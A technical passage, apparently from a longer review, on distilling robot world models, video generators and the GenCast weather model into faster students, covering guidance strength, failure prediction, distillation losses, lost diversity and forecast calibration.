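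Sadeghi and colleagues could change the guidance strength in only one of the six models, NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super. They repeated the die scene at seven settings. The last column, calculated with their formula, gives the distance expected for a fair die with the same number of readable rolls.

| Guidance strength | Readable videos | Total variation distance | Expected from a fair die |
|---|---|---|---|
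| 1.0 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 78% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 3.0 | 97% | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 4.5 | 100% | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 6.0 (default) | 97% | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 7.5 | 100% | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 9.0 | 100% | 0.51 | 0.16 |

At the two lowest settings, the model's die rolls look fair, but between a fifth and a third of its videos are unreadable. The test is also weak with so few rolls. It reliably detects a bias towards one face only when the true distance is at least about 0.26 with 32 readable videos, or 0.37 with 16.

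Distillation can make the choice of guidance strength permanent. *Kairos* (2026) describes a four-step student of a robot video model, made with distribution matching distillation (DMD), which trains a student to produce samples that are likely under the teacher's distribution. The target was the teacher with guidance already applied, so the student inherits the guided sampling. If an engineer chose strong guidance to get clean video, the student would also inherit the distorted probabilities that come with it. It makes sense to measure calibration at several guidance strengths and choose one before distilling.

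### Models that expect success

A planner also needs the teacher to predict the consequences of bad actions. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a test in which the instruction specified that a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the world model generated a successful lift. The paper attributes this to training mostly on successes, which leads the model to generate the usual outcome. A planner that searches with such a model may not avoid a weak grip, because the model predicts that the lift will succeed anyway.

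Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tried to repair this fault in released models with a method called CureWM. They took successful recorded demonstrations and altered the actions from some point onwards. The six kinds of alteration included gripping too weakly, releasing too early and tilting the wrist, each at several severities. They then executed every altered sequence to check whether it failed, because most still succeeded. For the main experiment, this produced 242 training examples of failure and 580 of success. They fine-tuned the model on these examples and its original data, without changing its architecture or loss.

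There is a mathematical reason to use altered copies. If the data contain only one action for each situation, a model that ignores actions can fit the data as well as one that uses them. Now add a pair of examples with the same starting situation, one a success and the other a failure. A model that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success $p$, so its loss on the pair is

$$-\log p - \log(1-p) \;\ge\; 2\log 2 \approx 1.39.$$

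A model that distinguishes the actions can bring this loss close to zero. Xu and colleagues prove this for a simplified loss, so the proof motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that a real model will learn to distinguish the actions.

The main test used Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images and a score for expected success, called the value. A model was optimistic about a failing sequence if it gave that sequence a value above 0.5, and it raised a false alarm if it gave a successful sequence 0.5 or less. AUROC is the probability that a random success gets a higher value than a random failure, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares a model fine-tuned only on the original data with one repaired by CureWM, on four sets of simulated tasks.

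| Tasks | Optimism about failures | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

Only LIBERO-Goal supplied altered sequences for training, so the other rows test whether the repair transfers. LIBERO-10 shows why optimism is a bad measure by itself. The model's optimism is low there because it gives almost everything a low value. One likely reason is that the training values shrink by 1% for each step left in the task. Even a successful run therefore has a target below 0.5 with more than 69 steps to go, and these tasks are long. A lower threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it would not help the planner choose, because the values don't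 separate successes from failures (AUROC 0.493).

The LIBERO-Goal result is real but makes the repair look somewhat better than it is. It comes from the best of four repaired models, and the other three had optimism between 37.6% and 43.0%. Only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations that were absent from the original training data. The gains also varied by type of failure. AUROC did not improve for oscillation on contact. For wrist tilts, it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but false alarms rose from 35% to 68%. When Xu and colleagues left wrist tilts out of the repair data, optimism about tilts fell slightly in one group of tests but rose from 58% to 70% in another, so engineers can't count on the repair to cover types of failure that are missing from its data.

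The source of the failures seems to matter too. Xu and colleagues collected new failures by running the robot's policy, then trained one model on 140 of these and another on 140 altered demonstrations. They matched the number of failures per task, the successful examples and the training time. The average value of successful actions exceeded that of failing ones by 0.124 for the model trained on altered demonstrations and by 0.014 for the model trained on the policy's failures. But the test failures were also altered demonstrations, which gave the model trained on them an advantage, so the comparison doesn't show which would work better on failures that arise naturally.

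On a real robot arm, a model trained only on successes predicted a future resembling success for 27 of 30 failing attempts to move a cup. With CureWM, this fell to 10 of 30. The method needs someone to run failing attempts and check the results. That is acceptable with a cup but much less so with a walking robot on a staircase, where a simulator would have to supply most of the falls.

Better failure prediction did not make the robot better at its tasks. In a set of kitchen tasks, 5,000 steps of repair on grasping failures cut success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17, although longer training recovered most of the loss. The repair also changed the values more than the predicted images. On one set of LIBERO-Goal failures, optimism fell from 73% to 28% in the values but only from 56% to 45% in the images. A student that copies the images would miss much of the improvement, so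 engineers should test whichever output the student will learn from.

### Right success rate, wrong failure

Developers often judge a world model by whether it correctly ranks robot policies, the controllers that pick actions from what the robot observes. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is enough by running the same policies in seven world models and in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator or a real humanoid robot. The largest experiment covered five policies on 20 simulated two-armed tasks, with 50 runs per policy on each task. Experts labelled every failure by kind (a bad plan or a badly executed action) and by the stage of the task where it happened. Zhang and colleagues also ran the simulator a second time to measure how much results vary by chance.

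DW05, the model that best tracked success rates, had a correlation with the simulator across policies of 0.597 for success rates but 0.052 for the stage at which policies failed. The corresponding correlations for repeated simulator runs were 0.942 and 0.903, so chance explains little of the difference. The seven models' estimates of how often each kind of failure occurred were also off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.1 for the repeated runs. In a task that required arranging blocks by size, a policy failed at grasping the small block in 66% of simulator runs and at placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo the figures were 6% and 46%, so an engineer who relied on it would work on the wrong part of the task.

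For the third test, Zhang and colleagues looked for small changes to a scene that cause a large drop in success. They moved, rotated or resized one object in steps, and kept 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 points over ten runs each. They then measured all 60 pairs again with new runs, so that lucky results in the search could not inflate the final comparison. The world models understated the size of the change in 95.2% of 420 comparisons. In one pair, rotating a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

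These tests changed the scene, while a planner changes the actions, so the figures don't apply directly to planning. But a planner that favors speed or short routes will often search near the point where actions start to fail, and a model that understates the drop in success there will give similar scores to actions on either side of it. A model that underestimates success can also hide the drop. In a task where a robot puts a book in a caddy, a 10-degree rotation cut real success from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted 0% both before and after the rotation.

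One of the seven models, GE-Sim, started from a distilled checkpoint with 2 billion parameters, which Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned for the benchmark. Its correlation for failure stages was −0.004. These results don't establish that distillation caused the low correlation, because models without a distilled starting point did no better and the benchmark did not include GE-Sim's teacher.

### Repair, restrict or stop

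Repair should start with the teacher's decision-critical errors, and it makes sense if engineers can produce the missing outcomes and verify them.

Repairing a teacher does not guarantee that its student will inherit the repair. In *Distilling Physical Priors into Streaming World Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a video model with 14 billion parameters on about 120,000 clips of physical events such as collisions and spills. Its score on PhysicsIQ, which compares generated videos with recordings of real events, rose from 26.9 to 31.8. They then used three methods to distill it into students with 1.3 billion parameters. These students scored only 0.5, 1.7 and 1.6 points higher than students of the original teacher, and a few of their scores on other physics tests were lower. Most of the improvement seems to have been lost in distillation, although the comparison is loose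 because the teacher made five-second videos and the students made ten-second ones. PhysicsIQ also doesn't measure calibration. Training the students further, with rewards for plausible physics, added another 0.7 to 3.5 points. Anyone who repairs a teacher should therefore repeat the tests on the student and expect to repair it too.

If repair fails or costs too much, the next option is to restrict where the planner may use the model. This works only if the model's errors are confined to conditions that the robot can recognise. A rule such as "use the model only on thick ice" is useless if the robot can't tell thick ice from thin. Approval should also name specific conditions, because a model's accuracy can vary with the type of change it has to predict. In WorldFailBench's main experiment, Ctrl-World predicted the direction of change correctly for 76% of the changes in object size but only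 36% of the rotations. GE-Sim did better on rotations (59%) than on sizes (42%). Neither model is good enough to trust with a serious hazard. The teacher's uncertainty estimates could help to enforce a restriction if they pass a separate test. Some limits can't be drawn from past data alone, as with weather models and record-breaking events.

The last option is not to distil, which is the right choice if the teacher can't separate safe actions from unsafe ones for a hazard the robot will meet, and repair leaves it near chance, as on LIBERO-10. A fast copy would let the planner test more candidate actions, giving it more chances to exploit the same errors. The project may still be able to get a fast model another way. A physics simulator was quick enough to control the four-legged Go1 robot, and a compact model trained directly on real outcomes, including failures, would at least not inherit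 this teacher's mistakes.

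## Choosing the distillation loss

The loss is the number that training minimizes, and it determines which errors a student learns to avoid first. A fast student usually lacks the capacity to copy everything its teacher predicts, and some losses barely increase when the student leaves out a hazard.

Suppose a teacher predicts how far a robot's foot will slip sideways, in centimetres:

$$p(x) = 0.95\,\mathcal N(0,1) + 0.05\,\mathcal N(8,1)$$

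Here $\mathcal N(m,v)$ is a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The foot usually lands close to its target, but one step in 20 slips by about 8 centimetres. The robot falls if the slip exceeds 5 centimetres, so the teacher's predicted chance of a fall is 5.0%. The student is much simpler and can output only one bell curve or a single number.

### Four losses on one slippery step

Squared error compares a single prediction $\hat y$ with each outcome $y$:

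$$\mathcal L_{\text{SE}} = \mathbb E_{y \sim p}\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big]$$

This leads to the mean trap again: the best prediction is the average, 0.4 centimetres, and the student never predicts a fall.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in units called nats. It gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. Forward KL averages over the teacher's outcomes:

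$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb E_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right],$$

where $q$ is the student's distribution. It heavily penalises a student that gives very low probability to something the teacher predicts. If the student were $\mathcal N(0,1)$, its divergence would be 1.40 nats, nearly all of it due to the slips. The best single bell curve has the teacher's mean and variance, $\mathcal N(0.4, 4.04)$, and a divergence of 0.50 nats. Its chance of a fall is 1.1%, which is too low but still visible. The wide curve also creates false alarms: it predicts a slip of more than 3 centimetres in the opposite direction 4.5% of the time, compared with 0.13% for the teacher.

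Reverse KL averages over the student's outcomes instead:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

Reverse KL divergence penalises the student for generating outcomes to which the teacher gives low probability. The wide curve does badly under this loss, at 0.80 nats, because it often predicts slips of 3 to 5 centimetres, which the teacher almost never does. The best student is close to $\mathcal N(0,1)$, with a divergence of only $-\log 0.95 \approx 0.05$ nats. It leaves out the slips and puts the chance of a fall at about 3 in 10 million. The rarer the hazard, the less the divergence rises when the student omits it. For a slip with a probability of one in 1,000, the increase would be 0.001 nats.

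Consistency losses work differently. A diffusion teacher can turn noise into a sample along a fixed path, and the student learns to jump from any point on the path to its end. Two points on the same path should therefore give the same answer:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb E\Big[d\big(f(x_t,t),\ f^-(\hat x_s,s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_t$ is a sample at noise level $t$, and $\hat x_s$ is the point the teacher reaches from it at a lower noise level $s$. The student is $f$, $f^-$ is a slowly updated copy of it that supplies the target, and $d$ measures distance. In this one-dimensional example the paths cannot cross, so the largest 5% of noise values lead to slips. A student with enough capacity would preserve that 5% chance. A student limited to a single bell curve can only shift and stretch the noise. If it fits the teacher's endpoints by squared error, its distribution is about $\mathcal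 N(0.4, 2.86)$, with a 0.3% chance of a fall.

| Loss | Best single-curve student | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, for comparison | – | 5.0% |
| Squared error | 0.4, with no spread | 0 |
| Forward KL | $\mathcal N(0.4, 4.04)$ | 1.1% |
| Reverse KL | close to $\mathcal N(0,1)$ | 0.00003% |
| Consistency | $\mathcal N(0.4, 2.86)$ | 0.3% |

In the pond example, the robot took the detour if the chance of an accident exceeded about 4%. With the same threshold, it would avoid this step when planning with the teacher but take it when planning with any of the four students. A planner that allows at most a 1% chance of failure would still reject the step when using the forward KL student, but not when using the others.

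Changing the student's output can help more than changing the loss. WestWorld's student gives a probability for each of 256 bins, so it can represent both the normal steps and the slips. It trains on cross-entropy, which equals forward KL plus a constant. With enough capacity and data, such a student could keep the full 5%.

### How DMD loses an outcome

Forward KL needs the student's probability for each teacher sample, and few-step image and video generators usually can't compute one. Distribution matching distillation (DMD) avoids the problem by following the slope of the reverse KL. It uses the score, which is the direction in which a sample would become more likely, and how steeply. At each training step, the student turns noise $z$ into a sample $G_\theta(z)$, and the algorithm adds fresh noise to get $x_t$. The frozen teacher estimates the score of $x_t$ under its own distribution.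 A second network, trained continually on the student's samples, estimates the score under the student's distribution. The difference between the two scores determines the update:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{DMD}} = \mathbb E\left[w(t)\,\big(s_{\text{student}}(x_t)-s_{\text{teacher}}(x_t)\big)\,\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta}\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters and $w(t)$ is a weight for each noise level.

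All the samples come from the student. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an outcome the student never generates adds nothing to the loss, so training gets no signal to bring it back. In the slip example without added noise, the score at 3 centimetres is −3 for the student $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and −2.9999 for the teacher. The two scores differ noticeably only above about 4 centimetres, where 3 in 100,000 of the student's samples fall.

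The scores also contain little information about how often each group occurs. If a student produced both normal steps and slips, but produced slips only 0.5% of the time, its score near each group would be almost the same as the teacher's. The added noise helps with both problems, because heavy noise blurs the two groups together and the teacher's score then reflects both. This may be why real DMD students lose only part of their variety.

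### The same teacher with three losses

Most comparisons of released models change the loss, the teacher and the training data together. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, held the teacher and the student architecture fixed. Their teacher was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator that they ran for 50 steps, and every student used four steps. They trained students with three losses:

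- DMD2, a later version of DMD that adds an adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones and the student learns to fool it.
- ADD, which uses an adversarial loss without distribution matching.
- MeanFlow, a consistency-style loss that fits the teacher's average velocity along its sampling path.

They measured coverage with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples satisfies the prompt. For continuous scores, they used a version that takes the best of $k$. If a single sample succeeds with probability $q$, then pass@k is $1-(1-q)^k$, averaged over prompts. Suppose one model succeeds half the time on every prompt, while another always succeeds on 60% of prompts and never on the rest. With one sample, the second model scores higher, 60% to 50%. With ten samples, the first succeeds on 99.9% of prompts and the second still on 60%. A planner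 that draws 30 futures to look for a fall depends on coverage in the same way.

By the end of training, the DMD2 student at the standard guidance strength beat the teacher with few samples but fell behind with many. The ADD student beat the teacher with up to 16 samples and trailed it with 32 and 64. The MeanFlow student stayed ahead at every sample count. Raising the guidance strength to 7 widened the DMD2 student's deficit at 64 samples to more than 11 points. Guidance can't explain the whole decline, because DMD2's coverage also fell late in training at a strength of 1. Coverage had improved at first, so earlier versions of a student are worth saving and testing too.

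MeanFlow may beat its teacher on pass@k partly because its images are better, since pass@k counts successes and doesn't compare distributions. But Wang and colleagues also measured how much the images for one prompt differed from each other. This diversity stayed almost constant for MeanFlow and shrank sharply for DMD2. For ADD it was stable but well below the teacher's.

Their tests of five public students fit the same pattern, though less cleanly. With one sample per prompt, every student beat its teacher on all four benchmarks. Within 256 samples, the teacher had overtaken the student in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The other four all involved LCM-SDXL, which uses a consistency loss. Sana-Sprint combines consistency with an adversarial loss, and its teacher overtook it. The largest reported gap was for Z-Image on GenEval2, where the teacher had failed on 1.1% of prompts after 256 attempts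 at each, and the student on 16.8%.

Both losses that did badly on FLUX had an adversarial part, so that experiment can't isolate the effect of distribution matching. Video provides some evidence about that effect.

### Where a video student loses its variety

Many fast video models generate video in chunks of a few frames and cache each finished chunk to guide the next. *Uncertainty DMD* (Duan, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studied students of this kind built on Wan2.1, an open video model with 1.3 billion parameters. It measured variety with the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct videos in a set, computed from DINO image features. A student trained with DMD and no adversarial loss scored 2.6, compared with 4.5 for the original Wan model, so distribution matching can reduce variety by itself. Adding an adversarial loss left the score at 2.6.

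To find where the loss happens, they split the variance of each new chunk into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi) = \mathbb E_C\big[\mathrm{Var}(\phi \mid C)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_C\big(\mathbb E[\phi \mid C]\big),$$

where $\phi$ describes the new chunk and $C$ is the cache. The first term is variety that the sampler adds now, and the second is variety inherited from the past. For each of 100 prompts, they generated eight different caches and continued each one in eight ways. The inherited share was 94% with one chunk in the cache, 96% with two, and 97% with three or four. A high share is not a fault in itself, because later frames should depend on earlier ones. But it means that if the early chunks all look alike, the later ones will hardly differ either.

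A swap test on Causal Forcing, another DMD student, gives stronger evidence. The test uses the slow teacher for some chunks and the student for the others. The table gives Vendi scores computed with three different image networks.

| First chunk | Later chunks | CLIP | Inception | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Teacher | Student | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Student | Teacher | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
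| Student | Student | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Having the teacher generate the first chunk recovers most of the lost variety, while having it generate all the later chunks recovers almost none. It is unclear how far this applies to robots, because these models start from text and have to generate the whole scene in the first chunk. A robot's world model starts from camera images, so the important uncertainty may come later, when the foot touches the ice. An engineer could repeat the swap at the moment of contact to find the chunk in which the slip disappears.

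### Averaging in a consistency student

A consistency loss does not guarantee coverage, especially with one sampling step. *RAPiD* (Reddy, Barua and colleagues, 2026) used a consistency loss to distil a diffusion model that proposes routes for a self-driving car. The student generates 32 candidate routes in two steps, and a separate critic network picks the best. This cut the time per decision from 101 to 18 milliseconds. The student is not a world model, because it proposes actions and does not predict their consequences, but it has the same difficulty keeping several distinct possibilities.

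Reddy and colleagues measured the spread of the student's samples in AntMaze, a set of simulated tasks in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze. The standard deviation across samples was 0.044 with one step, 0.081 with two and 0.086 with four. The recorded actions had a standard deviation of about 0.77, but that figure covers all the maze positions in the dataset, so it should exceed the spread at any one position. The success rates are easier to interpret. On four mazes, the one-step student scored zero, while the two-step student scored between 49 and 81 out of 100. Reddy and colleagues explain that a single step from pure noise averages opposing routes into an action that follows neither.

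In driving, cutting the steps from two to one lowered the no-collision score from 0.955 to 0.890, where 1 is perfect. The second step added about 6 milliseconds, which seems well worth it. Four and eight steps gave no further gain because the student had been trained for two.

Extra terms in the loss can also cause a collapse. RAPiD's training adds a small reward for routes that the critic rates highly. The version used for driving still worked with this reward, but the same kind of reward cut another consistency student's score on one maze from 82.3 to 2.0. An engineer who adds a reward for safe or successful outcomes to a world model's loss should check that the student still predicts failures.

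### One answer per question

The number of samples taken from the teacher also matters. In sequence distillation, a language model (the teacher) writes an answer to each question, and the student learns to give that answer a high probability. This approximates forward KL with enough questions, but if there is only one answer per question, training leaves out the other answers the teacher might have written.

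Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, distilled the small language model GPT-2 into the smaller DistilGPT2 on biomedical questions. The students' answers varied less than the teacher's. This result depends on the setup. In another experiment, 20 students started from the same parameters and learned from the same teacher answers, and they varied slightly more than their teacher.

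A clearer warning comes from their classification experiments, in which each student learned only the teacher's most likely label, without its probabilities. On a task of predicting forest type, a simple student matched its teacher's accuracy (71.7% for both), but its average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.41, compared with the teacher's 0.80. With 10,000 test examples, a difference this large in the average is very unlikely to be chance. Cui and Pei do not count it as significant because the ranges of entropy for teacher and student overlap, but those ranges describe how much entropy varies between examples, not the margin of error in the average.

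The same problem can arise with a world model if the teacher supplies only one sampled future per state. In the slip example, 19 out of 20 states would show no slip. A student can still recover the 5% by learning from many similar states together, but if it memorises each state, it will be certain and usually wrong about the risk. Drawing five futures per state raises the chance of including at least one slip from 5% to 23%, but sampling then takes five times as much compute.

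Using several teacher answers per question helped only partly in the language experiment. With five answers, the $R^2$ between the teacher's variability on each question and the student's rose from 0.07 to 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match. Cui and Pei also got good results by averaging teacher responses. Averaging makes sense if the responses differ only by noise, but averaging physical futures would bring back the mean trap.

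### Repairs and their costs

Engineers who want DMD's image quality can try to restore variety afterwards. Three recent methods attempt this, each tested on a student of the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1.

During both training and use, Uncertainty DMD gives the network a slightly wrong, randomly chosen noise level for the first chunk, and it usually adds noise to each finished chunk before storing it in the cache. The change to the first chunk produces most of the added variety. However, adding random variation does not necessarily give outcomes the right probabilities. If a repair widened the $\mathcal N(0,1)$ student's spread by 30%, the chance of a fall would still be only 0.006%.

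In *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe ReSeed, which copies the teacher's behaviour more directly. Replacing only the first step of a four-step image student with the teacher's steps over the same interval raised diversity from 0.214 to 0.312. They then trained a small set of added parameters, active only in the first step, to reach the same point as the teacher from the same noise. This brought diversity to 0.294 and increased the running time by 0.4%. The training requires access to the teacher but only about 8,000 pairs of prompts and noise, and it leaves the student's original parameters unchanged.

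The full teacher's diversity was 0.269, so the repaired student was more varied than its teacher. That may be welcome in an image generator, but in a world model it would be a reason to check whether the extra outcomes are realistic, since a student can also predict too many falls.

Data-Forcing Distillation brings in outside examples. In half of the training steps, it computes the teacher's score on a video from a dataset instead of on the student's own sample:

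$$g = \mathbb E\Big[\big(s_{\text{student}}(G_\theta(z)) - s_{\text{teacher}}(x_{\text{data}})\big)\,\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta}\Big]$$

Chen and colleagues intend this to pull the student towards outcomes it has missed, but the formula does not guarantee that. If the videos follow the teacher's distribution and the algorithm picks them independently of the noise $z$, the teacher's score averages to zero over them. The remaining term pushes the student to spread out in general, without favouring the missed outcomes. In practice the dataset's distribution differs from the teacher's, so the videos may still add useful information.

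The method also needs a student already trained with DMD2, because training failed to converge when it started from the teacher's parameters. To prepare the data, Chen and colleagues grouped a million videos into 1,000 clusters and selected the good clusters by hand. A larger Wan model had generated those videos, so the "real" data were synthetic. For a robot, someone would have to make sure the dataset contains falls.

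The table uses DINO features to compare the repairs. Uncertainty DMD uses the Vendi score, while the other two use average differences between videos, so only the shares of the gap are roughly comparable.

| Repair | Student's variety | Original Wan model | Share of gap recovered | Some of the costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty DMD | 2.6 → 3.3 | 4.5 | 37% | Lower visual consistency and aesthetic score |
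| ReSeed | 0.337 → 0.429 | 0.501 | 56% | Lower image quality, looser match to the prompt |
| Data-Forcing Distillation | 0.190 → 0.205 | 0.301 | 14% | Curated videos and a DMD2 student to start from |

Data-Forcing Distillation did better on camera movement, where it roughly doubled one measure of variety, from 9.1 to 18.5. The teacher scored 30.6. But when Tang and colleagues tested the released model on other prompts, its DINO diversity was no better than the DMD2 student's (0.336 versus 0.337), although its CLIP diversity was higher. Whether a repair appears to work can therefore depend on which features are used to measure diversity.

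### Visual variety and hazards

Almost all of this evidence comes from images, videos and text, and none of these experiments measured how often a distilled world model predicts a physical hazard. A student can produce visually diverse videos and still miss hazards. For example, it could vary the lighting, camera angle and floor colour but show the robot staying upright every time. A student whose videos differed only in whether the robot's foot slips, with slips occurring at the right frequency, would score much lower on diversity but be far more useful to a planner.

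The mathematics carries over to world models. Reverse KL penalizes the student only slightly for dropping rare outcomes, whether they are unusual pictures or falls. For a trajectory model, it therefore makes sense to start with an output that can represent several outcomes, such as bins, and train it with forward KL on the teacher's full probabilities. For a video or other diffusion model, a consistency-style loss with at least two sampling steps is the better starting point, though it may reduce visual quality. In the video tests by Wang and colleagues, the consistency student's quality score stayed below the teacher's however many samples they drew. A planner can probably tolerate slight blur as long as it doesn't hide hazards such as ice on the floor.

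If only a DMD student is good enough or fast enough, engineers can at least check it for severe underestimates of risk before building anything around it. They can choose a state in which the teacher predicts a fall 5% of the time and draw 60 futures from the student. A student that had kept the 5% rate would produce no falls in only 4.6% of such tests, so seeing none is strong evidence that the student predicts falls too rarely. The test is much weaker for smaller reductions, because a student that had halved the rate would still produce at least one fall 78% of the time. Distinguishing 5% from 2.5% takes several hundred futures, which a fast student can generate with little compute.

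## Keeping probabilities calibrated

Weather forecasting gives the most direct evidence on whether distillation preserves probabilities, because researchers have distilled a large probabilistic model and scored the students' forecasts against the weather that followed. The teacher is GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind. It takes the state of the global atmosphere now and 12 hours ago, and generates one possible state 12 hours ahead. Feeding each result back in extends the forecast to up to 15 days. Different random noise gives a different forecast, so a set of 20 or 50 forecasts shows the range of weather to expect. These forecasts are like the rollouts a planner uses, except that GenCast takes no actions as input.

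### GenCast in a single pass

GenCast normally makes dozens of passes through its network for each 12-hour step. Yang, Briant and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles*, used a version that makes 39, and trained a student that makes one. The student has the teacher's architecture and starts from its parameters. For each training example, they drew 24 forecasts from the teacher and 24 from the student, and minimised

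$$\mathcal L = \|\bar x_S - y\| + \beta\Big(\mathbb E\|X_T - X_S\| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\|X_S - X_S'\|\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the weather that occurred, $\bar x_S$ is the average of the student's forecasts, $X_T$ is a teacher forecast, and $X_S$ and $X_S'$ are two student forecasts. The weight $\beta$ was 2, after rescaling the two parts to similar sizes. The term outside the brackets makes the average forecast accurate. The bracketed part is based on energy distance and is smallest when the student's and teacher's distributions match. One of its terms pulls the student's forecasts towards the teacher's, and the other pushes the student's forecasts apart. Without the second term, the bracketed part would be smallest if the student repeated one central forecast.

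DMD's matching term uses only the student's samples, while this one also uses the teacher's. An outcome the student never produces therefore still affects the term if the teacher produces it. A set of 24 teacher forecasts has a 71% chance of including an outcome whose probability is 5%, and a 21% chance of including one whose probability is 1%.

Yang and colleagues compared this student with two other one-pass students of GenCast, one trained with a consistency loss and one with DMD plus a term that fits its forecasts to teacher samples. Each model made 25 forecasts of the next ten days from 12 starting dates in the second half of 2022. The new student had the lowest root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the three, and its CRPS stayed close to GenCast's. The average forecasts of the other two were also competitive in the first few days, but their CRPS worsened faster, and their spread-skill ratios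 were below one, so they were overconfident. An engineer who checked only the average error of short rollouts could have approved either of them.

The new student kept more of GenCast's spread. It matched or beat its teacher on most variables at short and medium range, and did worse mainly at long range. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the energy distance, because the new student also learned from real weather, while the other two learned only from the teacher.

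For 20 forecasts, one 12-hour step took 21.4 seconds on an NVIDIA GH200, compared with 112.5 seconds for GenCast. That is 5.2 times faster, although the number of passes fell 39-fold. At these speeds, 20 ten-day forecasts would take about seven minutes instead of 37.

Yang and colleagues also forecast Typhoon Nanmadol, which struck Japan in September 2022, from six days ahead. The student's track was closer to the real one than GenCast's for most of the forecast, while the DMD student's track was badly wrong after the third day. The student also predicted a stronger storm core than its teacher did, so forecasting in one pass did not smooth out the typhoon. But one storm can't show whether the student gives strong storms the right probability, because a student that strengthened every storm would also have predicted a stronger core here.

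### What lost spread costs

Suppose a planner sets a safety margin that, according to the forecast, only 1% of outcomes will exceed. With Gaussian errors, the margin is 2.33 predicted standard deviations. If the predicted standard deviation is only 0.6 times the true one, the margin is really 1.40 true standard deviations wide, and about 8% of outcomes exceed it. The increase is proportionally larger for stricter limits. A margin meant to allow 0.1% would allow 3.2%, 32 times the intended rate.

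Common scores make this loss look small. The table assumes Gaussian errors and a correct average forecast. Its second column uses the version of the spread-skill ratio that Yang and colleagues report, which is the average distance between two forecasts divided by the average distance between a forecast and the outcome. If $r$ is the forecast spread as a share of the true spread, this ratio equals $\sqrt2\,r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, which is closer to one than $r$ is.

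| Forecast spread as a share of true spread | Ratio used by Yang and colleagues | Increase in CRPS | Outcomes beyond a "1%" margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | – | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 4.9% | 8.1% |

A student whose CRPS is only 1% worse than its teacher's could therefore cause three times as many failures as the planner allows. CRPS also depends on the accuracy of the average forecast, so a student can improve its CRPS while becoming overconfident. Anyone setting a safety margin needs to check the spread separately or, better still, count how often real outcomes exceed the margin.

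### Adding CRPS after distillation

Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*, distilled GenCast in two phases. They first used moment matching, which trains the student so that the average clean state each partly noised sample could have come from is the same for student and teacher. Their student took eight passes per step instead of the 59 taken by the version of GenCast they used, so it was about 7.5 times faster. They then trained it further to lower its CRPS against real weather, with a penalty for moving away from the distilled model.

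Two forecasts per example are enough to estimate CRPS. Training the student to minimize CRPS rewards it for spreading its forecasts only as far as the real outcomes justify. The table compares the results with GenCast's on 2018 forecasts of up to 7.5 days. The last column gives the share of combinations of weather variable and lead time on which each model beat GenCast.

| Model | CRPS compared with GenCast | Share won |
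|---|---|---|
| Moment matching, original settings | 1.32% worse | 4.9% |
| Moment matching, tuned settings | 0.82% better | 75.0% |
| CRPS training on noised real weather | 1.11% better | 89.2% |
| CRPS training on the student's own noised forecasts | 1.51% better | 93.0% |

Tuning the distillation improved CRPS more than the later CRPS training did, but the tuned student was still overconfident. The CRPS training largely fixed this, making the student's spread as good as GenCast's or better for every variable except humidity. The training used only 12-hour forecasts, yet the student's advantage over GenCast grew at longer lead times. This is encouraging for planners because it suggests that better one-step probabilities can also improve a whole rollout. The version with the best CRPS had slightly worse spread than the version trained on real weather, so choosing a student by CRPS alone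 would have picked the less well-calibrated one.

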